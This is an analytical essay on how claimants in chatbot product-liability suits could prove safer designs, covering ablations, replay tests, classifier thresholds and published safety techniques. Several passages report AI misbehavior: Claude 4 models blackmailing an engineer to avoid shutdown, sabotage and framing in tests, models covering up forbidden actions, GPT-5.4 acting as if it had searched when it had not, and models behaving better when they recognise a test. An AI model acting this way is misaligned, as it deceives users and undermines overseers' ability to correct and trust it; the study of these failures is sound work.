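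If every competitor's model failed too, that weakens a claim that rests on a competitor's product, and it is some evidence that the problem was hard. But "every model failed" usually means only that every model failed at least once. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were each flagged for harm at least once in nearly half of their conversations with Liao's simulated users. A lawyer could truthfully say that they failed, as Grok and Character.AI did, although the rates of repeated harm ranged from 10% to over 90%. In *DelusionEval*, the share of replies that facilitated harm ranged from zero to 11.6%.

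The test itself may also have caused some of the shared failure. A competitor's model given a transcript full of another model's bad replies has to continue a conversation it might never have reached on its own. An API test also leaves out safeguards that the competitor's users would have had.

Even if competitors' models really do fail in the same way and just as badly, that doesn't prove a safer design was impossible. Chatbot makers copy one another's methods and compete for the same users, and many train their models on human ratings that can reward flattery, so they may all have made the same avoidable mistake. The claimant doesn't need a prototype, and the Institute's comments don't require that any manufacturer had adopted her alternative. Negligence law similarly distinguishes common behavior from reasonable behavior. Rane (2024) notes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that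 the average person may sometimes text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. Industry custom is evidence of what was reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

A developer's failure is harder to explain when its competitors' models succeed. In McBain's study, all three companies' models declined every very-high-risk question when someone asked it directly. A chatbot that answered such a question in 2025 did something its main competitors already avoided, at least in the first message of a conversation.

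## Tests that change one part of the system

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on the social network X. An update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said it had run "multiple ablations" to find the cause and had traced it to three lines of the system prompt. These lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

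An *ablation* is a test that removes or changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed. Testing Grok with and without those three lines isolates their effect, which comparing Grok with Claude can't do. If Grok fails less often without the lines, by more than chance would explain, the lines caused the extra failures. The test also gives a claimant a specific alternative design, Grok with the lines deleted, which a defendant could hardly call a different product.

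### Running the test

Suppose a claimant argues that a chatbot should have had its memory switched off. Her expert would start with the model snapshot that wrote the messages in the lawsuit, if the developer still has it and a court orders access. Every other setting should also be as it was when the model wrote the messages. The expert would then make a second copy and change only the memory setting, switching it off.

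Before seeing any answers, the expert writes down which situations to test and what counts as a failure. The expert then sends both copies the same messages many times, because answers are sampled randomly and one answer proves very little. Running both copies over the same days, in random order, is safest in case something else in the system changes. Graders score the mixed answers without knowing which copy produced them, and the expert compares the two failure rates.

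Blind grading is difficult because some answers reveal which copy of the system produced them. For example, a mention of the user's dead dog points to the copy with memory, and a blocked answer points to the copy with the stricter classifier. The expert can remove only some of these clues. Asking graders narrow questions, such as whether the answer discouraged the user from telling a parent, leaves less room for their opinion of the feature to affect the score.

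Each kind of change needs a different test. For a system prompt, the expert deletes or adds a sentence and samples new answers. For a classifier threshold, the expert may not need new answers at first, because saved scores show which messages a lower threshold would have caught. A session limit has no effect until the conversation reaches it, so the expert has to test what happens afterward, including whether the user starts a new conversation. Some rules can't be removed by deleting text. For example, OpenAI's instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" was in its Model Spec. If the model learned that rule in training, deleting the sentence now would not change the model's behavior, although an expert could add a contrary instruction to the system prompt.

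Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause. A chatbot might fail on 20% of answers. Turning memory off lowers the rate to 18%, and so does a better prompt, but making both changes lowers it to 5%. Tested separately, neither change would seem to matter much. OpenAI blamed several changes acting together for the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. An expert who suspects a similar interaction can test all four combinations, and the claimant can propose both changes as a single alternative.

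### How many answers the test needs

If p₁ is the failure rate of the product as sold and p₂ is the rate of the alternative, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, so a test of two equally safe versions would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 860 answers per version.

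| Failure rates to tell apart | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 2% and 0.5% | 860 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.05% | 8,700 |

These numbers are affordable when a program sends the messages and another model grades the replies, but much less so if clinicians grade every reply. An expert might have a model grade all the replies and clinicians check a random sample from each version.

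A model can pass a test without a single failure and still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 answers without a failure, the expert can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%. At a 1% rate, about 40% of conversations with 50 risky turns would still contain at least one failure, so a jury might overestimate how much safety the 300 answers demonstrate.

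The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from the same conversation tend to fail together. Ten answers from each of 86 conversations therefore contain less information than one answer from each of 860 conversations. Sampling one conversation 860 times gives a precise failure rate for that conversation but not for any other. A claimant may need both to test many conversations, to show that the alternative is safer for users in general, and to sample her own conversation many times, to show that it would have mattered in her case.

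Small samples of real conversations are a particular problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and found that chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. With so few messages, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, even before accounting for some messages coming from the same people.

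An expert who runs enough tests can also find a difference by chance. If 20 different prompts all have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work at 95% confidence. The other side is entitled to ask how many prompts the expert tried. The best protection against this problem is for the expert to name the alternative in writing before testing begins.

### Published tests of prompts, memory and length

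*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of a system prompt for this purpose. A language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in scenarios written by clinicians, and talked to 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations. In half of the conversations, the chatbots had no system prompt. The other half differed only in adding one, which gave the user's age range and told the chatbots to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence, encourage support from trusted people and refuse harmful requests.

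| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Every chatbot improved with the prompt. This is good evidence that a cheap alternative existed if the complaint is that a companion app made a teenager dependent on it or flirted with her. But the prompt did not improve how the chatbots responded to hints of suicide, so it would probably not have helped a boy who hinted at his plans but never stated them.

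The results have other limits. The chatbots without the prompt had no instructions, whereas consumer apps already have a system prompt, so adding these sentences to a real app might achieve less. The prompt combined several instructions, and the test can't show which of them worked. Many answers improved only from bad to mediocre. On emotional dependence, the share that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%, leaving about 18% that fully met it. A language model graded the answers, and its agreement with clinicians on whether an answer was good enough was moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect), based on only 58 judgments.

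Two studies tested how memory affects sycophancy. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models factual questions together with stored notes about the user's beliefs. The notes distorted 97% of the median model's answers. But the researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that caused failures, so the 97% can't be used to estimate what ordinary users experience. An expert who repeated the same questions with memory switched off would probably exaggerate the benefit of removing it.

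*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 students. The researchers asked five models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations, and measured how often the models agreed with the user too readily. The profile increased this by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when it saw the full conversations. A claimant therefore can't apply one model's result to another. OpenAI's remark that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases is consistent with these results, but only a test of GPT-4o would show how much memory contributed to that model's sycophancy.

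*Recalling Too Well* (2026) separates those two routes. Its tests give a model no history, the full conversation, or only the notes that one of three memory systems extracted from that conversation. The paper measures how often an answer that was correct without any history changes to the one the user would prefer. This is useful in a lawsuit because it excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

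The evidence on conversation length comes mainly from Moore and colleagues, who added earlier messages to real conversations and found that failures to discourage self-harm became more common. A long conversation with a bad chatbot also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, so they adjusted for how often the same behavior had already appeared. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with a rise of about four percentage points in delusional replies and a fall of about four points in replies that discouraged harm. Sycophancy did not clearly change. These results somewhat support a limit on session length, but a user can immediately open a new session, and memory may carry much of the old conversation into it.

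### Replaying the claimant's conversation

A *replay test* feeds a recorded conversation to a changed system to see how it would have answered. The test is appealing in court because it uses the claimant's own words. The expert cuts the conversation off after one of her messages and has the changed system write the next reply. The expert can do this at every message and sample many replies each time. As with a competitor's model, the expert must also run the same replay on the unchanged system for comparison.

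In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this method using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They had a new model write the next reply to older conversations, then compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the actual rates after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five, and their correlation with the actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2.

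The largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product. A claimant's expert would have the same problem without the correct system prompt or memory. A model is less likely to recognize a test that replays real conversations than one that uses invented ones, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When OpenAI's researchers had a model judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% for real use.

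This research would make it awkward for OpenAI to dismiss replay tests as unscientific. OpenAI could fairly answer that its researchers predicted average rates over a huge number of users, which is much easier than saying what would have happened to one person. Anthropic also uses replays, which it calls "prefilling", and says it has newer models continue troubled conversations that users shared through its feedback button. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations. A claimant, however, usually has her own.

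The main weakness of a replay test is that after the first changed answer, the real user would have written something else. Suppose a boy told a chatbot in January that he felt hopeless, and it praised his insight. In February he wrote again, more desperately. If the changed system had told him in January to talk to his brother, he might have done so and never sent the February message, or he might have argued, lied about his intentions or gone to another chatbot. The replay still gives the changed system the February message, even though he wrote it after receiving praise rather than that advice.

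### Scoring one answer, simulating the user, or branching

The simplest remedy is to score only the next answer. Moore and colleagues replay each conversation this way and never feed a new reply back into it, so every answer responds to something a real person wrote. The method works best early in the conversation, before the original chatbot has said much. Later, the changed system has to recover from the original's bad replies. A good result there is strong evidence for the claimant, but a bad one is hard to interpret.

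Scoring single answers can't show whether the alternative would have kept the whole conversation safe. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes conversations with real users as the best test of that, but an expensive one. Testing a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide on suicidal people would also be indefensible. OpenAI's researchers simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their predictions. But they were trying to predict average rates across ordinary traffic, and a lawsuit over months of conversation is more likely to depend on how each reply led to the next.

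The second remedy is to have another language model play the user, so the conversation can continue. These simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration, which made the chatbots appear more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), conversations with simulated and real users had about the same length and structure, but the simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for real users, and used polite phrases twice as often.

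Neither study involved people in crisis, and the problem could be worse with them. Someone who is thinking about suicide may hide it, joke about it or reject every suggestion. In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three chatbots had passed direct tests of crisis response, but all three failed when a simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several messages. A simulator that states its intentions politely and accepts the hotline number would have missed these failures. Clinicians can check a simulator for realism. In Mock and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked it.

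An expert could give the simulator the claimant's own messages to imitate. The simulator would probably sound more like her, but opposing counsel could rightly object that its messages are still the expert's theory of what she would have done.

With branching, the expert doesn't have to choose one theory of how the user would reply. The expert runs the conversation to an important point, makes several copies and continues each with a different reply from the user. Mock and colleagues did this whenever a chatbot offered help or refused a request. After an offer of help, the teenager accepted in one copy and declined in another. After a refusal, the teenager might accept it, rephrase the request or apply emotional pressure.

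When teenagers declined help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the special system prompt but by only 1.6 points with it. An expert who simulated only agreeable teenagers would therefore have underestimated how much the prompt helped with stubborn ones. The prompt helped less on mental health diagnoses. When teenagers pushed back after the chatbot set a limit, the failure rate rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it.

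The best test for a lawsuit would probably combine all three methods. The expert would start from the real transcript, branch at several early points, score the first new answer at each, and then continue with a range of simulated user reactions. If the alternative does better whether the user accepts help, refuses it or lies, the parties have much less reason to argue about which reaction was likely. If it does better only when the user accepts help, the case depends on evidence about the real person, which a replay can't provide.

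### The classifier scores in *Raine*

The *Raine* complaint contains unusually detailed numbers for testing the effect of lowering the safety classifier's threshold. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm between September 2024 and April 11, 2025. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The last image Adam uploaded scored 0%.

| Threshold for acting | Messages caught | Flagged messages missed | Final image |
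|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 377 | 0 | Missed |
| Above 50% | 181 | 196 | Missed |
| Above 90% | 23 | 354 | Missed |

If these figures are right, the strictest threshold, 90%, would have missed 94% of the flagged messages but still triggered 23 times. A system can flag a person without catching every message, so the date of the first trigger matters more than the number of messages missed. If one of the 23 messages dates from December, a system that acted on it would have had months to make a difference, but if they all date from April, it would have had days. An expert would need the full log to determine the dates and to confirm that OpenAI's system recorded these scores at the time, rather than someone producing them later by running the messages through its public tool.

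No threshold above zero would have caught the final image. A claimant whose alternative depends on detecting that image needs a better classifier, or one that takes the earlier conversation into account. The image's score shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but according to the same complaint, the tool gave the most important image a score of zero.

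The design must also specify what happens when a score crosses the threshold. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, so a classifier that triggered one more referral might have changed little. *Lost in Delusion* reports that models recognized a user's distress when asked about it directly, but that some failed to intervene when the distress was expressed as part of a delusion. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots recorded before replying. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, 58% still failed, compared with 14% when it planned every step. The difference may partly be because the cases with complete plans were easier. Even so, a claimant should propose both a threshold and an action, such as pausing the conversation, sending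 it to a human reviewer or notifying a parent.

### False alarms

A lower threshold also affects users who are not at risk. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users in October 2025. This illustration assumes that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, are at risk in a given week, and that a classifier judges each user once a week with 99% accuracy for both groups. It would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 8 million, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. Even with 99.8% accuracy, there would be 1.6 million false alerts and 1.2 million true ones.

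Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert does. If it displays a hotline number, 8 million mistakes do very little harm. Anthropic designed its detection system to cover people who are worried about someone else and people writing fiction about suicide, because the system responds by offering resources. Ending 8 million conversations would be much worse, and some of those people might have been getting useful help. Having people check 9.2 million alerts a week, at five minutes each, would take about 19,000 full-time staff. A developer could reduce that number by reviewing only accounts that appear to belong to minors. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16.

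Most classifiers judge messages rather than people, which makes false alarms more common. Suppose that an ordinary user sends 50 messages a week and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, independently. About 39.5% of ordinary users would get at least one false flag that week. Suppose also that someone at risk sends 20 worrying messages a week and the classifier catches half of those messages. Waiting for a fifth flag before acting would still identify 99.4% of people at risk.

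| Rule (illustrative) | At-risk users identified | Other users wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment per user, 99% accurate | 1.2 million | 8 million |
| Act on the first flagged message | 1.2 million | 316 million |
| Act on the fifth flagged message in a week | 1.2 million | 116,000 |
| The same, if 0.5% of other users often discuss suicide | 1.2 million | 4.1 million |

The third row shows the appeal of scoring whole conversations. Random errors rarely happen to the same person five times in a week, whereas someone in danger tends to return to the subject. The fourth row is more realistic, because not all errors are random. A nurse, a novelist or a bereaved parent might get flagged every day. If one in 200 ordinary users is flagged this often, the number of false alarms rises to 4.1 million. A system that reads the conversation, rather than counting flags, might learn to distinguish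 these users from people in danger, but somebody would have to measure how well it does.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that all the companies it discusses had filters for individual messages, but that safeguards for longer conversations were still a known weakness. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's technology could already analyze whole conversations and would have found clear warning signs in Adam's. There is some evidence that acting on a running score helps. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers adjusted a chatbot's replies according to how delusional the user's language had become, which substantially weakened the conversation's tendency to grow more delusional.

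According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. A rule that acted on the fifth flag in a week would probably not have triggered in December, but it would have by April. If OpenAI kept the scores, it could find the exact date the rule would first have triggered in an afternoon, and it could run the same rule on a random sample of other users to count the false alarms.

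## Published safety techniques as proof of feasibility

Some alternative designs only require changing something the developer already has, such as a classifier threshold or a sentence in a system prompt. Others, such as a less sycophantic model, may need a technique that the developer has never used. A claimant can cite published research to show that the technique existed. AI companies and universities publish many papers on making models safer, and most describe a method and report a measured result.

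A paper that demonstrates a safety technique saves the claimant some work, since somebody has already built and tested the technique. But an experiment is weaker evidence than a competitor's product, because nobody had to sell the result, support it or find out what millions of users would do with it.

### Custom, standards and the state of the art

Custom is what companies in an industry ordinarily do. A technical standard is a written specification, often agreed on by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The state of the art is broader than either because it includes safety technology that nobody has adopted yet. Research papers are mostly evidence of the state of the art. A developer will often respond with custom, arguing that even if the technique existed, no company was using it.

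That response has been weak since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radio receivers had missed reports of a coming storm. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent and wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." The tug owners had an easier task than most AI developers, though, because they could have bought a radio and carried it aboard. A company that reads about a training method has to prepare data, train its own model and check what else has changed. A safety classifier is more like the radio because it runs alongside the model.

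Courts treat technical standards much as they treat custom. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reviewed 107 decisions and found that following a standard almost never settles a case, and that departing from one is rarely enough to lose it. Courts care more about what a party is using the standard to prove. The sample is not comprehensive, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the section classifying the cases. One footnote merges two unrelated cases under one name, so a lawyer should read the decisions before citing them.

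Two of those decisions are especially useful for dating a safety technique. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the claimant cite a standard issued after the product was made as evidence that a more stable design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Supreme Court of Mississippi held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. By the same reasoning, a paper from August 2025 could help to show that a design was possible in April 2025, if the researchers used only tools and data that companies already had in April. The paper would be poor evidence that the defendant should have known about the design then.

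The rules also vary by state. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the Supreme Court of California held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that a jury may consider industry custom only to judge whether an alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. In the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI might therefore be able to present evidence that no competitor used a technique, but only to argue that the technique was impractical, not that OpenAI had been careful. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was stricter in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), barring makers from defending a design by showing that it complied with industry standards or government regulations. That ruling concerns compliance, so it probably wouldn't stop a claimant from using research to show that a safer design was possible.

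Few AI standards would help either side with a design claim. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard for managing AI systems, both date from 2023, before GPT-4o. They cover how an organization should identify risks, test for them and keep records. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the ISO standard describes a management system and doesn't specify any single measurable safety property. A claimant could use it to argue that a company's testing was careless, but it doesn't cover how much weight to give users' ratings in post-training. An expert in a case about a ladder can often cite a standard for the ladder itself, but an expert on chatbots will usually have to rely on research papers.

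### What a publication date proves

Researchers know a technique by the time they publish it, and they may have known it for much longer. For example, Anthropic has used a set of training methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but it didn't publish them until May 2026. A claimant suing Anthropic would want its internal records, which would show when the methods first worked. If she sued OpenAI instead, she would have to use the publication date unless OpenAI had discovered something similar itself. The Texas statute makes her case slightly easier because it also counts knowledge that was reasonably achievable at the time.

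She should also check which version of the paper was public on the relevant date, because researchers often revise papers and add results. The company would also have needed time to adopt the technique. A week would be too short to change post-training, but a company would struggle to defend a year's delay if it had released five major updates in that time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Publication also reduces the burden on other developers of adopting a technique. Before publication, the burden in Hand's formula includes the search for a method that works and the failed attempts along the way. Afterward, a competitor can skip much of that search, so omitting the technique may become unreasonable even if the risk stays the same.

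### Techniques a claimant could name

A method for training models against sycophancy has been public since August 2023, when Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote artificial exercises in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, but the correct answer doesn't depend on that opinion. They then gave several versions of Google's PaLM model, the largest with 540 billion weights, a short round of extra training on these exercises. Afterward, the models sided with the user up to about ten percentage points less often on questions with no right answer. That is a modest improvement on a narrow test, since agreeing with someone's politics in a single message is very different from validating a teenager's despair over several months.

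OpenAI later trained against sycophancy more directly. According to its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the default GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a drop of 64%. The two models differed in many other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the reward signal.

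A claimant could also propose training a model to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI used this method on o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and described it in *Deliberative Alignment* in December 2024. OpenAI put its safety rules in the prompt and had a model write out reasoning that applied them. It then removed the rules from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model would learn to recall the rules. A further round of training rewarded answers that another model judged to follow the rules. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. The main drawback is that the model has to write out its reasoning before every answer, which takes time and computing power.

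Before Adam Raine died, OpenAI was already selling a product that used this technique. The obvious alternative design would have sent his most worrying conversations to o1. But a model trained this way learns whatever rules the company gives it. OpenAI's rules in early 2025 barred the model from ever quitting a conversation with a suicidal user, so better training might have made it follow that rule more faithfully.

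OpenAI changed its approach again with GPT-5, publishing a method called safe completions in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether to refuse by judging the request. Under the new method, OpenAI scores the model's answer during training, penalizing unsafe content and rewarding whatever help the model can safely give. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave more helpful answers than o3, which it had trained with the earlier method, and that GPT-5's remaining failures were less serious. Safe completions would suit a claimant who accepts that a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal person but thinks it should have said something else. The difficulty is that Adam Raine and Alice Carrier had both died before OpenAI published the method.

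Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, published in January 2025, check both the user's messages and the model's answers without changing the model itself. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a model generate many examples of each. It tested the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more computing power. A successor published in January 2026 cut the extra computing to about 1%.

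Those are the most impressive figures here, but Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Very few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for such weapons, whereas many have good reasons to talk about suicide. Someone in danger may also never say anything that a written list would forbid. Anthropic's paper proves that a company could build a strong classifier from written rules at a tolerable cost by early 2025, but not that an equally good one was possible for conversations about self-harm.

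Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. In *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), Anthropic and its collaborators had models answer the same questions with and without a trait such as sycophancy, and recorded the average difference in internal activity. Subtracting that difference while a model wrote reduced the trait, but also made the model less capable in general. Applying a similar adjustment during training reduced capabilities less. They tested two open models with about 7 and 8 billion weights, far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The technique is inexpensive and can target sycophancy specifically, but a developer could fairly say in 2025 that nobody had shown it working in a product like ChatGPT.

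### Training a model on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the models were acting on their own and using software tools.

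They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last column of the table applies the formula for averted failures to their results.

| Extra training | Misbehavior | Original failures averted, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% | 32% |
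| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% | 86% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% | 95% |
| A small set of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | about 1% | 95% |
| The advice without its final rewriting | 19% | 14% |

In any given case, examples that explained the good behavior would have made the difference, though plain examples of it probably would not have. To produce the explained examples, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its role and to act openly within the rules, then deleted those instructions before training. OpenAI had done much the same with its safety rules.

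The success of the advice data was more surprising. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only helps the user think it through, so they look very little like the tests. Yet about 3 million tokens of this data, roughly as much text as 25 novels, worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. A developer would struggle to argue that 3 million tokens of training data is expensive.

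The last row matters most for a claimant who wants to cite this work. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. A claimant's expert would therefore have to specify the full training method, including the rewriting, because "training on ethical advice" does not by itself describe a design that works. A defendant that had tried a cruder version could truthfully testify that it had failed.

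Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on made-up documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of software tools to existing safety exercises produced a smaller gain, even though the exercises didn't require the tools. These experiments show that Anthropic could reshape a model's conduct at low cost. None of them measured how Claude treats a suicidal user, so they leave open whether the same training would have changed the conversations in the lawsuits.

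### From the experiment to the product

A defendant's simplest objection is that the technique worked on somebody else's model. The best available test of this objection is a replication of OpenAI's research. In 2026, OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behavior on several other tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people intend. OpenAI did not release its scenarios or data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own and tried the method on open models. They reproduced the main results on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subjects it hadn't trained on and better resisted prompts telling it to play a harmful character.

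On two other companies' models, the gains were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Either explanation could help a defendant. If the data was the problem, a competitor reading OpenAI's paper in 2026 would have lacked the most important part of the technique, which was good enough data. If the newer models were already good, the technique would have prevented fewer failures. But the experiment used only 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts at every step, or about 51,000 answers in all. A large developer could train on far more.

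*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging for claimants. It describes how AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for post-training fixes for ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single high-end chip, checked the scores and tried again. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), reports that the agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable.

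A court would also care that the best fixes worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with several rounds of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. The fixes beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For a claimant injured in late 2026, this is strong evidence that a company could have reduced a known, measurable problem quickly and cheaply.

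This evidence is much weaker for a claimant injured in 2025, because no company then had Claude Opus 4.8 to do the searching. She could argue that the agents only combined older methods, as any competent team could have done. To support this, an expert might check whether every part of a successful fix had been published by the date of the injury. A defendant would answer that the parts look obvious only because a machine has since found the right combination. The defendant could point to the 28 experienced researchers, who did not do as well when given a working day.

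The model in those experiments trained in half an hour on one chip, so it must also have been fairly small. A model 4.7 times larger could still be far smaller than ChatGPT's. Kutasov and colleagues tested commercial models, so their results are easier to apply to another commercial chatbot. But they caution that they have no systematic evidence about scale and that other companies' models may respond differently.

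A developer also applies many kinds of training to the same model, and later training can undo the effects of earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by giving a smaller Claude model more training after it had trained on the documents about the constitution. The benefit lasted, and the model continued to improve, but the later training was also meant to make the model less harmful. They say they would not expect their methods to prevent cheating if other training rewarded it. By analogy, a company that taught its model good reasons not to flatter people, but also rewarded it for every thumbs-up, might still have ended up with a model that flatters. An expert would have to propose changing the reward as well as teaching the reasons.

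Safety training may also weaken when another company gives the model a new identity. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude. Companion apps routinely give a model a new name and personality. None of the tests involved a companion character, but an app maker could reasonably doubt that a technique proven on a model called Claude would still protect users when the model plays one.

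### Whether alignment training generalizes

A safety technique is most useful to a claimant if it generalizes, meaning that it improves behavior in situations unlike those in training, because her conversation was almost certainly not in any training set. Two statements from Anthropic, seven months apart, seem to conflict on how often techniques generalize.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that some of their training carried over to very different situations, as with the advice to users. A defense lawyer would surely quote to the jury what Lindsey (2026) wrote that December in *Interpretability team priorities update*: alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and was one of the researchers behind persona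 vectors.

The two statements can both be true if most training generalizes badly and a few methods do much better. Lindsey was describing what usually happens across the company's efforts, while Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best methods they had found after trying many. Their failures included training a model on scenarios like the tests, which improved its test scores but not its behavior on separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

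But developments between the two statements support the pessimistic view. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had been using the newer methods for about a year by then, which may have made such incidents rarer but didn't eliminate them. He also reports that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. That could become a problem for any technique that relies on a model reasoning through written rules, because the written reasoning may no longer determine the answer.

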